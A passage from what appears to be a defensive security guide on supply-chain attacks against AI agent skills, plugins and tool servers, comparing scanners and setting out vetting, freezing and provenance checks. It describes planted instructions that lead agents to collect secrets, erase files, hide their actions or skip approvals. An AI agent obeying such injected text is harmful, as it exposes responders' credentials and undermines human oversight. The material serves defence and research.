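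A scanner can also flag such a skill for behavior that its registry listing doesn't mention. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) shows that the registry's scanner had rated another Stitch skill "suspicious" four days earlier. That skill's instructions might have made an agent install packages or request a secret key, and the listing mentioned neither. Nothing shows that AIR wrote this second skill. Honest authors who fill in the listing carelessly would trigger the same warning, so a reviewer may learn to ignore it.

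The skill's registry page, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), showed 27,500 installs, which supports the scale of AIR's figure of 26,000 but doesn't show how many agents opened the changed page. Help Net Security writes that AIR's component spread "before being pulled", but Hoppe found the file still on GitHub on 23 September. Anyone who controls the linked address could start the attack again without changing that file.

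Snyk's survey of public skills rates outside addresses that control an agent's behaviour as a medium risk. That seems too low for a response workstation. A memory-forensics skill could reasonably send the agent to an online manual for the right version of a tool, and the agent would read that manual while it had access to the evidence and the responder's credentials.

A remote tool server can also change after review, because its operator can replace the code at any time without any visible change on the responder's workstation. The operator can also rewrite the tool descriptions that the model reads, and the Model Context Protocol lets a server announce mid-session that its list of tools has changed. Such changes are useful when a vendor adds a function, but a responder's earlier approval does not cover the new descriptions unless the harness compares them with the old ones and shows her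 the differences.

A local server can change after review even though the program is on her own machine. The launch command in many set-up guides fetches the newest version of the package every time the harness starts the server. If the colleague copied such a command from the log-search server's instructions, his review stopped applying as soon as the volunteer published another version.

Koi reported in September 2025 that postmark-mcp, an email tool server, had worked as described for fifteen versions, and that the next version secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. The tool still sent the emails correctly, so its users had little reason to look at the code again.

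### When someone else controls the publisher's account

An attacker may also take over a publisher's old account name. Many skill registries don't store the skills they list and only link to repositories on GitHub. If a repository's owner renames the account, anyone can register the old name. An attacker can then do so without a password or a break-in and create a repository with the same name as the original, and the registry's old link will lead there. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) described this method in March.

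According to Help Net Security, AIR's SkillJacking research found 925 skills in active use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, with a reach of 134,000 agents. Both figures come from AIR, and Help Net Security doesn't report who took over the skills or whether any harm followed. The figures are evidence that skills change hands unnoticed on a large scale, but they don't show that 134,000 machines were infected.

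Pinning a plugin to a specific commit, when the pin works correctly, limits what a new owner of the plugin's GitHub account name can do. Forte Group's *When Nothing in the Repository Appears Malicious* describes a researcher who searched Anthropic's community marketplace for plugins whose GitHub accounts no longer existed. The researcher claimed one of the abandoned account names and posted a copy of the genuine project. The marketplace's homepage button then sent users to the researcher's repository without a warning, but the marketplace had pinned the plugin to a commit identifier, and different code could not match that identifier.

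AIR argues that Plugin4Shell removes this protection and that "the chain is proven end to end", although its evidence is weaker than that claim. AIR demonstrated both a takeover and Plugin4Shell, but an attacker who claims an abandoned GitHub name can't simply combine them. The takeover method that CraftedSignal describes works on GitHub, which blocks the names that Plugin4Shell needs in three of the four agents. Takeovers are dangerous even without Plugin4Shell, because many skills have no pin and their users will receive whatever the new owner publishes.

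A publisher can also lose control of its releases while keeping its account. This happened to Cline in February 2026, and to Trivy in the first stage of its compromise. According to Pillar Security, the attacker used a stolen token to publish a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension on Open VSX, a public catalogue of extensions. The extension contained code meant to make the coding agents already on a developer's computer collect sensitive information and send it out. Because the agents could search for secrets, the attacker didn't need to write code specifying where each developer kept them.

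The attacker also deleted 97 earlier Trivy releases, along with their checksums (short values for confirming that a download is intact) and contents lists. The whole attack took under 45 minutes. A responder who wanted to compare her installed copy with the original would not have found the original on the project's own page.

In July 2025, an outsider got a hostile instruction into the official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, for the VS Code editor. The instruction directed the assistant to erase the user's files and delete cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and said that a formatting error had prevented the instruction from working. Checking that the extension came from Amazon would not have exposed the instruction, because Amazon had published the release itself.

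### Was Plugin4Shell the first?

AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is wrong if taken literally. The Amazon Q release came more than a year earlier, and Adnan Khan reported the weakness in Cline's release process in January 2026. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, public by February, described how a marketplace plugin could influence which software libraries Claude Code installed. AIR's own test skill, which exploited the trust between registries and agents, passed a scanner's check in April, nearly five months before AIR published Plugin4Shell.

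The claim may be defensible if it counts only flaws in the agents' own installation code, and excludes attacks and weaknesses in single projects. AIR may then have found the first such flaw shared by several major agents, which would still be an important discovery because a marketplace can't fix it for them. But a team that believed the broader claim might conclude that updating Claude Code and Codex had solved the supply-chain problem. The update adds one missing check but doesn't protect against a publisher that has been taken over or a web page that has changed.

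### Updating, waiting and freezing on a response workstation

The same update system delivers both repairs and attacks. A team that turned off automatic plugin updates in May 2026 would have avoided any replacement plugin delivered by the background updater. If it had also turned off updates to the agent, it would have missed Anthropic's repair in June. Trent recommends disabling automatic updates wherever the agent doesn't fully verify what it downloads. That is sensible for plugins, but the agent still needs a way to receive fixes.

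On a workstation it uses in incidents, a team can install updates as soon as they appear, wait a fixed period such as a week, or freeze a reviewed set of tools in a local copy and change it only on purpose. The table applies each choice to the cases above.

| Case | Update at once | Wait a week | Freeze a local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Malicious version, if the update fell within about three hours | Safe | Safe |
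| The moved trivy-action tags | Malicious code during the attack | Malicious code during the attack, because the familiar tag itself had changed | Safe |
| Plugin4Shell in Claude Code | Repaired in mid-June | Repaired a week later | Flaw remains; plugins already installed stay unchanged, but a new one could be a substitute |
| AIR's test skill | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed, unless the workstation can't reach the outside page |

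Updating immediately has the worst record in these cases, but the selection is biased against it because nearly all of them are software supply chain attacks. Quick updates would look much better in a list of flaws that intruders exploited in outdated programs. Unlike an ordinary laptop, a response workstation may also be idle for weeks and then download every missed update in the first minutes of an incident, when nobody has time to notice that something has changed.

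Waiting works when other people install the bad version first and someone reports it. A one-day delay would have avoided both Trivy 0.69.4 and the bad Cline release. It would not have been enough for the copied Paperclip skills, which stayed up for weeks, or for AIR's test skill, which AIR exposed two months after the scanner approved it. Waiting also does not protect against an intruder who replaces a plugin on a company's own Git server, because there are no earlier victims elsewhere to report it.

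Freezing gives the most predictable result during an incident, because the team knows what it reviewed and a hostile release published that night can't reach the machine. The risk grows with time. AIR published Plugin4Shell three months after Anthropic had repaired it, so a workstation frozen in early June would by then have had a publicly known flaw. The release notes gave no warning of it, covering matters such as connection drops and scrolling, and Digital Matters found no advisory or vulnerability number for it. A team that updates only when it sees a security notice would therefore have had no reason to install the repaired version.

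A frozen copy can also preserve malicious code. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that when a registry removes a malicious skill, installed copies remain until their owners delete them by hand. Installing a clean version may not remove the malicious code either. Trent describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family that adds a command to Claude Code's settings. The command runs at the start of every session and can remain after the user removes the package that added it.

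For most teams, it is best to freeze the tools while an incident is open and update them between incidents, waiting several days after each new release. A named person should be able to shorten the delay when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in something the team uses. The delay should probably be shorter for the agent program than for its add-ons, because a fault in the agent can weaken the protection around every component. The agent still needs some delay, though, because Cline and Amazon Q have both had bad releases.

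A version freeze has to cover the launch commands of local tool servers, or the newest version will load at the next start. It can't cover remote servers that someone else operates or web pages that a skill refers to, though the team can save copies of those pages and point the skill to the copies. For remote servers, the team depends on the operator to announce changes, and the responder on call should know which of her tools use such servers before she connects them to the case.

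## Vetting a component before it is installed

Freezing a toolset preserves whatever is in it, so someone has to examine each component before it is added. In the build-server case, nobody examined the memory-forensics skill. Vetting ranges from a glance at the publisher's page to an afternoon of reading by someone who knows forensic software. A registry can run the quick methods on every skill it lists, but the slow ones are practical only for the few components a team plans to use.

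Recall and the false-positive rate measure a vetting method's accuracy. Recall is the share of malicious components that the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

### Publisher checks and the marketplace test

The easiest check is to look up the component's publisher, maintainers and age in its listing and repository, and to see whether the vendor's own website links to it. A reviewer can catch an imitation with a similar name this way, but not a hostile change by the genuine publisher. Proving that a package came from the named publisher requires signatures and build records.

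Age and popularity are little help in judging a scanner's alerts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared repositories containing flagged skills with 1,500 randomly chosen repositories and found no clear difference in size, age, activity or popularity. On skills.sh, scanners flagged 16 per cent of skills with more than 1,000 installs and 19 per cent of all skills.

A registry listing may be even weaker evidence that a component is safe. For OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, researchers submitted a test entry to eleven registries of tool servers, and nine accepted it. Box dates the publication to 15 April 2026, and ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* names the researchers as Moshe Ben Siman Tov, Nir Zadok, Mustafa Naamnih and Roni Bar. They call the entry a malicious "trial balloon", meaning a demonstration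 rather than an attack on real users.

According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, the nine registries accepted the entry "with no review". Passing meant only that the registry published the listing. The test shows that most of the registries tested did not review the entry, but not how well a scanner would have performed. It did not cover skill registries such as ClawHub, which scans its skills.

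### Pattern matching

A pattern scanner searches the files for known signs of an attack. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) uses one as the first of three stages. It applies about 60 rules to look for threats such as password theft, hidden code and reverse shells (connections that give an outsider a command line). It also counts risky operations in the scripts and compares the skill's name with the 100 most popular names. On a $440 computer board, the scanner checked 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes and sent 6,871 to the next stage.

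Hou and Yang tested the scanner on 390 human-labelled skills, 55 of them malicious. It flagged all 55, along with 31.6 per cent of the harmless ones. They had set the alarm threshold just below the lowest score of any malicious skill in the same collection, so the perfect recall is less impressive than it looks. Another rule-based scanner, Kurt Payne's SkillScan-Security, also flagged all 55, but it flagged 91.6 per cent of the harmless skills, so it would save a reviewer little reading.

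An attacker can get past a rule by carrying out the forbidden action in a form the rule doesn't cover. Flowise, a program for building agents, allowed only certain commands to start a tool server. OX Security got around this in one step with npx, a permitted command that has an option for running any other command. Rules can also miss hostile instructions written in ordinary language, because these may contain no suspicious words.

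### Language models that read the text, and then the scripts

A language model can vet a skill by judging what its instructions would lead to. In the simplest version, the model reads only the skill's SKILL.md file. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores this text before anyone uses the skill and refers high-scoring skills to a person. The detector can catch an attack that the text states openly or prescribes as a set-up step, but it misses an attack that exists only in a bundled script.

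The attacker also writes the text that the reviewing model reads. When Saha and colleagues tested their copy of ClawHub's checks, adding a direct appeal to the reviewer to pass the skill reduced the share of skills rated malicious by less than five percentage points. Breaking the harmful act into items on a checklist that the agent had to complete before finishing worked better, and the checks rated 23.9 per cent of those skills completely clean.

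Reading the scripts as well lets a model compare what a skill claims with what it does. In the second stage of SkillSieve, a model answers four separate questions:

- Do the instructions match the stated purpose?
- Does that purpose require the permissions the skill requests?
- Does the skill conceal anything or try to bypass safety rules?
- Do the scripts do what SKILL.md describes?

This cut the false-positive rate from 31.6 to 8.4 per cent while still flagging all 55 malicious skills. In the third stage, three models from different companies vote on the skills that are still flagged and discuss any disagreement. This lowered the rate to 1.5 per cent, but the vote also wrongly cleared three malicious skills. The whole process costs about 0.6 cents per skill on average.

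These results may not hold for a new attacker because they rest on only 55 malicious skills, often from the same authors. Hou and Yang also trained a separate classifier, and its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.918 to 0.671 when they tested it on authors absent from its training data.

Yang and colleagues built Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard, in which a model explores the whole package. The model can open files, decode hidden text and check download addresses against Tencent's threat records, but it never runs the skill. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scanner found 99.7 per cent of the malicious skills in their test and flagged 6.6 per cent of the harmless ones. The figures were 96.4 and 1.2 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 99.0 and 18.7 per cent with GPT 5.5.

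The same team published the benchmark. It has 5,520 cases, but the published rates are consistent with a test on only 390 malicious and 166 harmless skills. If so, Gemini's false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent means it wrongly flagged two harmless skills.

### Repository context

Scanners disagree so often that an alarm from one of them is hard to interpret. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

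The researchers suspected that many alarms came from looking at a skill without the project around it. To test this, they took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 reviewer had flagged. A model then compared each skill with its repository's README and up to three other files. Only 15 cases (0.52 per cent) still counted as suspicious. The analysis cost about one cent per case.

The reduction is plausible, because a command to delete cloud servers looks alarming on its own but is ordinary in a cloud-management project. But 0.52 per cent is not the rate of malicious skills. To count among the 15, a skill had to match its repository, the repository had to look suspicious, and the project could not be a security tool, which ruled out forensic skills. The study also left out ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub repository to compare them with.

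An attacker can also supply a convincing repository. The person behind the malicious Paperclip skills copied the whole genuine project, so the skills would probably have closely matched the rest of the repository.

### Running a skill and recording what it does

The methods so far assess a skill without running it. A reviewer can also run it in an instrumented sandbox, a disposable system that records which files the skill opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. The reviewer has to supply an agent, a realistic task and test data. Running the skill can reveal hostile code that arrives in a later download, even if the package looks harmless. This approach misses anything that doesn't happen during the run, such as an attack that waits a week or acts only on a machine with a cloud login.

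Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, used such a sandbox to build a large test for scanners:

1. They listed 108 kinds of attack. Each combined a carrier (code, text or both), one of 15 harmful aims and a place to hide.
2. A language model with its refusals removed wrote the skills. It worked from 3,026 malicious Python packages and 20,961 prompt-injection texts, and disguised each attack as one of 3,458 genuine skills.
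3. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, received a task that matched the disguise. It ran in the sandbox for up to six minutes.
4. A skill passed if the recording contained a sign that its author model had declared in advance, such as contact with the attacker's address. It could also pass if a second model judged with enough confidence that the attack had occurred.
5. The first model could rewrite a failed skill up to three times.

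Of 3,757 candidate skills written as attacks, the sandbox confirmed 3,214. The rate was 94.5 per cent for attacks in code, 91.9 per cent for mixed attacks and 75.8 per cent for attacks in text alone. Some of the text-only skills it did not confirm were badly made, but others might have worked on a different task or agent, so a reviewer who relies on a sandbox could miss them.

For text attacks, a skill also passed if the agent recognised and refused the attack. The benchmark's "runtime-verified" label therefore does not mean that every text attack succeeded.

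They added 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, bringing the total to 3,944. For comparison, they took 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills that had passed its screening and assumed these were harmless. The table gives the results for all 12 scanner configurations, with false-positive rates calculated from the published counts.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
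|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
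| VirusTotal | Many scanning engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan (Mitchem) | Rules | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% |

The scanners with the highest recall all used a language model and raised many false alarms. Skill Security Scan flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones. AI-Infra-Guard did worse in this test than in its makers' own, though Guo and colleagues ran it with a small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

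VirusTotal's count of only four false alarms may understate how often it flags harmless skills. ClawHub uses VirusTotal in its own screening, so skills that VirusTotal would have flagged were less likely to get into the harmless set.

Guo and colleagues also give recall by type of attack for four configurations:

| Scanner | Attack in code | Attack in text | Attack split between both |
|---|---|---|---|
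| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

The researchers tested every scanner on the same 4,000 harmless skills, so there are no separate false-positive rates for code and text attacks. Sentry's full scanner found 97.6 per cent of the text attacks, which contradicts the researchers' claim in their abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. The other three scanners had much more trouble with text attacks.

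For incident response, the worst gap is in detecting skills that put biased or false content into an agent's output. AI-Infra-Guard detected 35.8 per cent of these skills, and Cisco's scanner with a model detected 32.1 per cent. A forensic skill of this kind could omit the intruder's process from the report without stealing anything.

The choice of test skills can reverse the ranking. VirusTotal's recall was 21.6 per cent on the full benchmark but 87.9 per cent on the 703 real malicious skills alone. Most of those skills tried to get the user or agent to install malware, which VirusTotal detects well, but it found only 9.1 per cent of the real skills that stole credentials. The full benchmark is more relevant to a team worried about a targeted attack, although one model wrote most of its attacks and they may resemble each other.

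Older security tools did poorly at telling malicious skills from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues tried 11 scanners and filters built for software packages or prompt injection. One flagged every skill in the test. Datadog's GuardDog, a package scanner, raised few false alarms but found only 15.4 per cent of the malicious skills. Combining pairs of these tools did not help, because neither tool compared a skill's code with its instructions.

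### Human review

A human reviewer can do what the scanners do badly, such as finding out who owns an address or noticing that a forensic instruction is wrong. But reading every file is slow, and a tired reviewer can miss one line in a long script. Nobody can read a compiled program the way they read a script.

The studies contain little evidence on how well people vet components. Two reviewers checked 300 of the generated skills in MalSkillBench and agreed that all were malicious, but the sample contained no harmless skills and the reviewers had the sandbox recordings. Two other reviewers examined 18 of the repositories in Holzbauer and colleagues' study and judged them all harmless. Neither exercise measured how often a reviewer would miss one malicious skill among many harmless ones.

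Judgements can also change. Hou and Yang's collection went through three rounds of human review in April 2026, but a further check in July reclassified a risky developer tool from malicious to harmless.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 0.16 per cent are malicious, the lowest of the survey rates given earlier. Suppose also that its scanner has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

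1. There are 160 malicious skills, and the scanner flags 152 of them.
2. There are 99,840 harmless skills, and the scanner flags 4,992 of them.
3. Of the 5,144 alarms, 152 are correct, or about 3 per cent. This share is the scanner's precision.

At the highest surveyed rate, 11.9 per cent, the same scanner would raise 11,305 correct alarms and 4,405 false ones. Its precision would rise to about 72 per cent, but only because more of the skills would be malicious.

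The next table repeats the calculation with measured scanners.

| Scanner | Correct alarms at 0.16% | False alarms at 0.16% | Precision at 0.16% | Precision at 11.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 152 | 4,992 | 3% | 72% |
| Sentry, full | 157 | About 23,400 | 0.7% | 36% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, in MalSkillBench | 139 | About 15,500 | 0.9% | 43% |
| SkillSieve, all three stages | 151 | About 1,500 | 9% | 90% |
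| VirusTotal | 35 | About 100 | 26% | 97% |

SkillSieve's row comes from a smaller and different test, so it does not prove that SkillSieve is better than Sentry. Hou and Yang report a precision of 91.2 per cent on a test set in which 14 per cent of the skills were malicious. Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful for comparing scanners, because precision depends heavily on the share of malicious skills in the test.

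A registry could not have people investigate 23,400 false alarms, but a security team vets far fewer skills. If it vets five harmless skills with Sentry's full scanner, it should expect about one false alarm. Spending an hour on that alarm does much less harm than installing a hostile skill, so the team should prefer high recall.

A clean result is useful against ordinary attackers. At the 0.16 per cent rate, a clean result from the illustrative scanner lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 12,000. That assumes the malicious skill resembles those in the test, but an attacker targeting one particular company can run public scanners on a draft skill and keep changing it until it passes them all.

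### Why forensic tools look hostile

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), the survey behind the 0.16 per cent figure, sets two conditions for calling a skill malicious. The skill must do something such as collect credentials or gain extra privileges, and its code must point to intentional abuse rather than a bug. A legitimate forensic skill can easily meet the first condition, so the reviewer has to infer intent, which isn't written in any file.

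Comparing the skill with its declared purpose helps less than usual. Yang and colleagues give the example of reading a .env file, where programs often keep passwords. That is normal for a configuration manager and suspicious for an unrelated utility. But a skill that openly offers to recover passwords from memory has a declared purpose that covers almost any access to passwords. The reviewer has to look at details:

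| Action | Legitimate reason | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts passwords and keys | Shows which accounts the intruder may have stolen | Takes them from the responder's own files, or sends them elsewhere |
| Requests administrator rights | Needs them to copy a running computer's memory | Requests them to analyse a copy that already exists |
| Contains pieces of malware | Uses them in rules that recognise the malware | Contains a complete program and runs it |
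| Makes antivirus software ignore files | Keeps it from deleting a sample | Switches it off for the whole machine |

Yang and colleagues' scanner has a middle verdict, "suspicious", for risky behaviour without clear intent. For forensic skills, that verdict may be of little use to the reviewer. Suppose a scanner flags 98 per cent of hostile forensic skills and 90 per cent of honest ones. A flag then raises the chance that a skill is hostile from the base rate of 0.16 per cent to only 0.17 per cent. The 90 per cent is a guess, since Guo and colleagues give no separate rate for forensic skills.

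Security tools should still be scanned, because a reviewer can use the scanner's individual findings to decide which lines to read first, even when the overall verdict is useless.

### Vetting the memory-forensics skill

The skill in the build-server case is short enough for one person to read in full. The following procedure would probably take half a day, including setting up a test machine. A team should do it before an incident.

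1. **Write down what the skill needs.** It has to read one copied memory image, run a named forensic program and save results in the case folder. It needs no administrator rights and no internet connection. Doing this first keeps the skill's own explanations from influencing the list.
2. **Download the package to a machine without case data or real logins.** Do not load it into an agent yet. Record a hash of every file, check the publisher and find out who owns each linked address.
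3. **Scan it.** Use a scanner that reads text and scripts together, and look up the files' hashes in VirusTotal. Expect alarms, and mark the lines that caused them.
4. **Read every file and every linked page.** For each command, note what it reads, what it changes and where the output goes. Compare the commands with the forensic program's own manual.
5. **Run the skill with the team's usual agent in an instrumented sandbox.** Use a practice memory image with a known hidden process and some fake passwords. Put fake SSH keys and cloud logins on the test machine as well, and watch whether anything touches them. Repeat the test with the forensic program missing, because the skill may then follow different instructions.
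6. **Run the forensic program by hand on the same image.** Compare the results with the agent's report. This is the best chance of catching a skill that hides a process or steers the conclusion.
7. **Have a second person check the notes and approve that exact version.**

The team should reject the skill if any of these is true:

- It contains a compiled program, locked archive or encoded text that the team can't inspect.
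- It downloads code or instructions while it runs, and the team can't replace them with a reviewed copy.
- It reads the responder's own keys, logins or environment variables. Finding passwords inside the memory image is part of its job.
- It contacts any outside address during the analysis.
- It requests administrator rights to read the copied image.
- It changes the agent's settings, the sources of its software or anything that runs at startup. Guo and colleagues found a public skill, project-init, that made Claude Code fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every session.
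- It tells the agent to hide its actions or skip an approval. Another skill that they found forbade the agent to explain what it was doing.
- It leaves out the known hidden process, or its results differ from the manual run and nobody can explain why.

A component might fail several of these tests because an honest author was careless. The team can remove the parts that failed and vet its own copy without deciding whether the author meant harm.

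The responder can't do all this vetting at two in the morning. Instead, she can have the agent read the forensic program's built-in help, which lists the commands she had forgotten, and propose each command for her approval. This will be slower than using the skill, but it won't bring instructions from a new author into the investigation.

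## Provenance and integrity checks

After the responder's team vets and approves the memory-forensics skill, it still has to make sure before the next incident that the copy on the response workstation is the one it approved. An integrity check shows whether files have changed since the review. When the skill's author releases a new version, the team also needs evidence that the release came from that author. Provenance is verifiable information on who published a component, from what source and by what build. Developers already have tools for both, but most are built for packages from ordinary software registries rather than folders of instructions.

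### What the controls on developer software prove

A content hash is the same kind of file fingerprint that forensic examiners record for evidence. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character value, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same value. If a file's current hash matches the one recorded at review, the file hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show who wrote the file, and it helps only if the team keeps the approved value where an attacker can't change it. The Trivy attacker deleted genuine releases together with their checksums.

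A lock file extends this to the libraries a program needs, and to the libraries those need in turn. It records an exact version of each, usually with a hash, so that every installation fetches the same set. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a catalogue of risks from an open community of security specialists, describes a skill for summarising videos that looked clean but loaded a library with a misspelled name, yutube-dl-core. That library installed a back door. A lock file would have kept the library from changing later, but a reviewer would still have had to notice the misspelling.

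A publisher signs a package by combining its hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who steals the secret key can also sign packages, so Sigstore, a free public service, avoids long-lived keys. npm's *Generating provenance statements* explains that Sigstore verifies a login token from the build system, issues a short-lived certificate containing the build's details, and records it in a public log designed to expose tampering. Anyone can obtain a certificate for their own project, so a valid signature offers little assurance unless someone also checks whose it is.

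A build attestation is a signed statement that ties a package's hash to the source code and the build process behind it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades builds:

- At Level 1, a record of the build exists, which helps to catch mistakes.
- At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
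- At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and from the signing keys, which protects against tampering during the build.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It saves time when a component turns out to be malicious, but it isn't evidence that the components are safe. A team with an SBOM for every tool could have found within minutes which tools contained the bad LiteLLM versions.

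A verified namespace ties a component's name to an account or domain that the publisher has proved they control. For example, the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry reserves names that begin with io.github.alice for the owner of the GitHub account "alice". This stops others from publishing under Alice's name, but a criminal can verify their own account just as easily.

A team can keep approved copies of components in a private mirror and allow its workstations to install only from there. This keeps out releases that nobody on the team has reviewed, although the mirror itself adds no evidence about a component. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes settings that help enforce this by blocking npm packages from Git repositories, web addresses, local files and local folders.

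### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and the packages carried valid attestations. SLSA (2026) traces the attack through three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own rights.
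2. The code put altered files into a cache that the release workflow also used, much as in the attack on Cline.
3. When the release workflow ran, the altered files searched its memory for a login token and used the token to publish on npm.

The attestations accurately named the right repository, workflow and build service, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

Several reports described the attestations as Level 3. The SLSA project says npm's attestations reach only Level 2, and that a service meeting Level 3 would have stopped the cache poisoning. The project is defending its own standard, but its argument is sound, because Level 3 requires build services to prevent one build from planting false entries in another build's cache. A responder who checked only for a provenance badge would have installed the malware whichever level was correct.

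The login token belonged to trusted publishing, a system in which npm accepts releases from a chosen workflow without a stored password. The TanStack attacker extracted one of these tokens and published with it, although npm says they "cannot be extracted or reused". In June, another npm worm spread through trusted publishing and again produced valid provenance, according to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The post partly blames a field that many maintainers leave blank when they set up trusted publishing.

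Eleven days after the TanStack attack, npm made staged publishing generally available. With staged publishing, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. If a project allows its workflow only to stage releases, a stolen workflow token is not enough to publish one. GitHub notes that the system is opt-in, and a maintainer could still approve a malicious version without reading it.

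### What they would prove for an agent's components

| Control | Skill | Plugin | Local tool server | Remote tool server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The instructions and scripts are the reviewed ones | The bundle is the reviewed one; plugins it depends on need their own hashes | The program is the reviewed one | Nothing about the code; a hash of the tool descriptions reveals changes in wording |
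| Lock file | Which libraries the scripts load | Which libraries its scripts and bundled servers load | Which libraries the server loads, if the launch command follows the file | Nothing the customer can check |
| Publisher signature | Who signed the folder | Who signed the bundle | Who signed the package | The web certificate shows who controls the address, not which code runs there |
| Build attestation | Which saved version of the source the folder came from | The same, and how any compiled parts were made | Which source and build produced the program | At most how the operator built a release, not that the server is running it |
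| SBOM | Libraries the scripts use, but not everything the text may lead the agent to install | The parts of the bundle | The libraries inside the server | Only what the operator chooses to disclose |
| Verified namespace | Which account or domain published it | Which account or domain published it | Which account or domain published it | Which account or domain published the listing |
| Private mirror | Only approved copies can load | Only approved copies can load | Only approved copies can load | Not possible, unless the operator lets the team run the server itself |

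Attestations are most useful for local tool servers. A reviewer usually reads the source code on GitHub, but the workstation installs a package from npm, and without an attestation nothing shows that the package was built from that code. A skill made only of text and scripts needs no build, so its Git commit identifier already identifies the exact content, provided the harness checks it.

Nearly every control for a remote server depends on trusting its operator. A well-known security vendor may deserve that trust, but the team can't confirm this by checking a hash.

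### An admission rule

A team can combine the controls by having the installer compare each package with the team's record of approved packages before any component reaches the workstation. A skill is a folder, so the team first packs the reviewed files into one archive and uses the archive's hash for the comparison.

```
admit(name):
    record  = inventory[name]            # no record: refuse
    package = fetch(record.location, record.version)
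    h       = SHA256(package)

    if h != record.approved_hash:                  refuse
    if signature does not verify for h:            refuse
    if signer is not in record.allowed_signers:    refuse
    if attestation is missing or invalid:          refuse
    if attestation.hash != h:                      refuse
    if attestation.source != record.source:        refuse
    if attestation.build != record.build:          refuse

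    install(package)                     # the same bytes as above
```

The attestation has to contain the hash h because an attacker could otherwise attach a genuine attestation for an old version to a malicious new one. The comparisons with the record are equally important, and SLSA bases verification on them. The user decides in advance what the provenance should look like and checks each package against that expectation.

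A check that can't finish must count as a failure. Before the MCP registry lists a container image (a ready-to-run software package), it checks that the publisher owns the image. GCVE's *OCI ownership validation fails open on upstream rate limits* reports that the registry skipped this check when the image's host was refusing requests because it had received too many. Publishers could then list other people's images under their own names. The final severity rating was low, but the same flaw in a team's installer would let it accept a malicious package whenever a verification service was unavailable. The team should therefore store signatures and attestations in its mirror, so that checks can still finish if responders have cut the internet connection.

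Comparing the hash after the download, and then installing those same bytes, prevents the mistake behind Plugin4Shell.

If the hash matches, the files are the ones the team reviewed, and the signature adds little. The provenance checks matter more when the team considers a new version, for which no approved hash exists yet. Somebody uploaded the bad Cline release from their own machine, so a team that expected an attestation from Cline's release workflow could have rejected it without reading any code, but only if Cline's genuine versions carried such attestations. The TanStack packages would have passed every provenance check, and only the lack of an approved hash would have kept them out.

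Many legitimate components would fail the rule. In npm's example of its verification command, all 1,267 packages have valid registry signatures but only 74 have attestations. The rule would block the other 1,193, though the example is an illustration and not a survey. The team can review a copy of such a component, store it in an internal repository and sign the archive. The record then lists the team as the allowed signer and the internal repository as the source. The signature proves that someone on the team approved these exact files, but not who wrote them.

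### What lies outside the hash

AIR's brand-landingpage skill would have passed the rule every time, because only the linked web page changed. The team can save a copy of such a page in the archive and hash it too, but the agent may still follow a link inside the copy unless something blocks its internet access.

For a remote tool server, the harness can hash the list of tools and their descriptions at approval, then check the current list against that hash at the start of each session and whenever the server announces a change. This would catch a newly poisoned description, but not an operator who starts copying every search to someone else, because the descriptions can stay the same.

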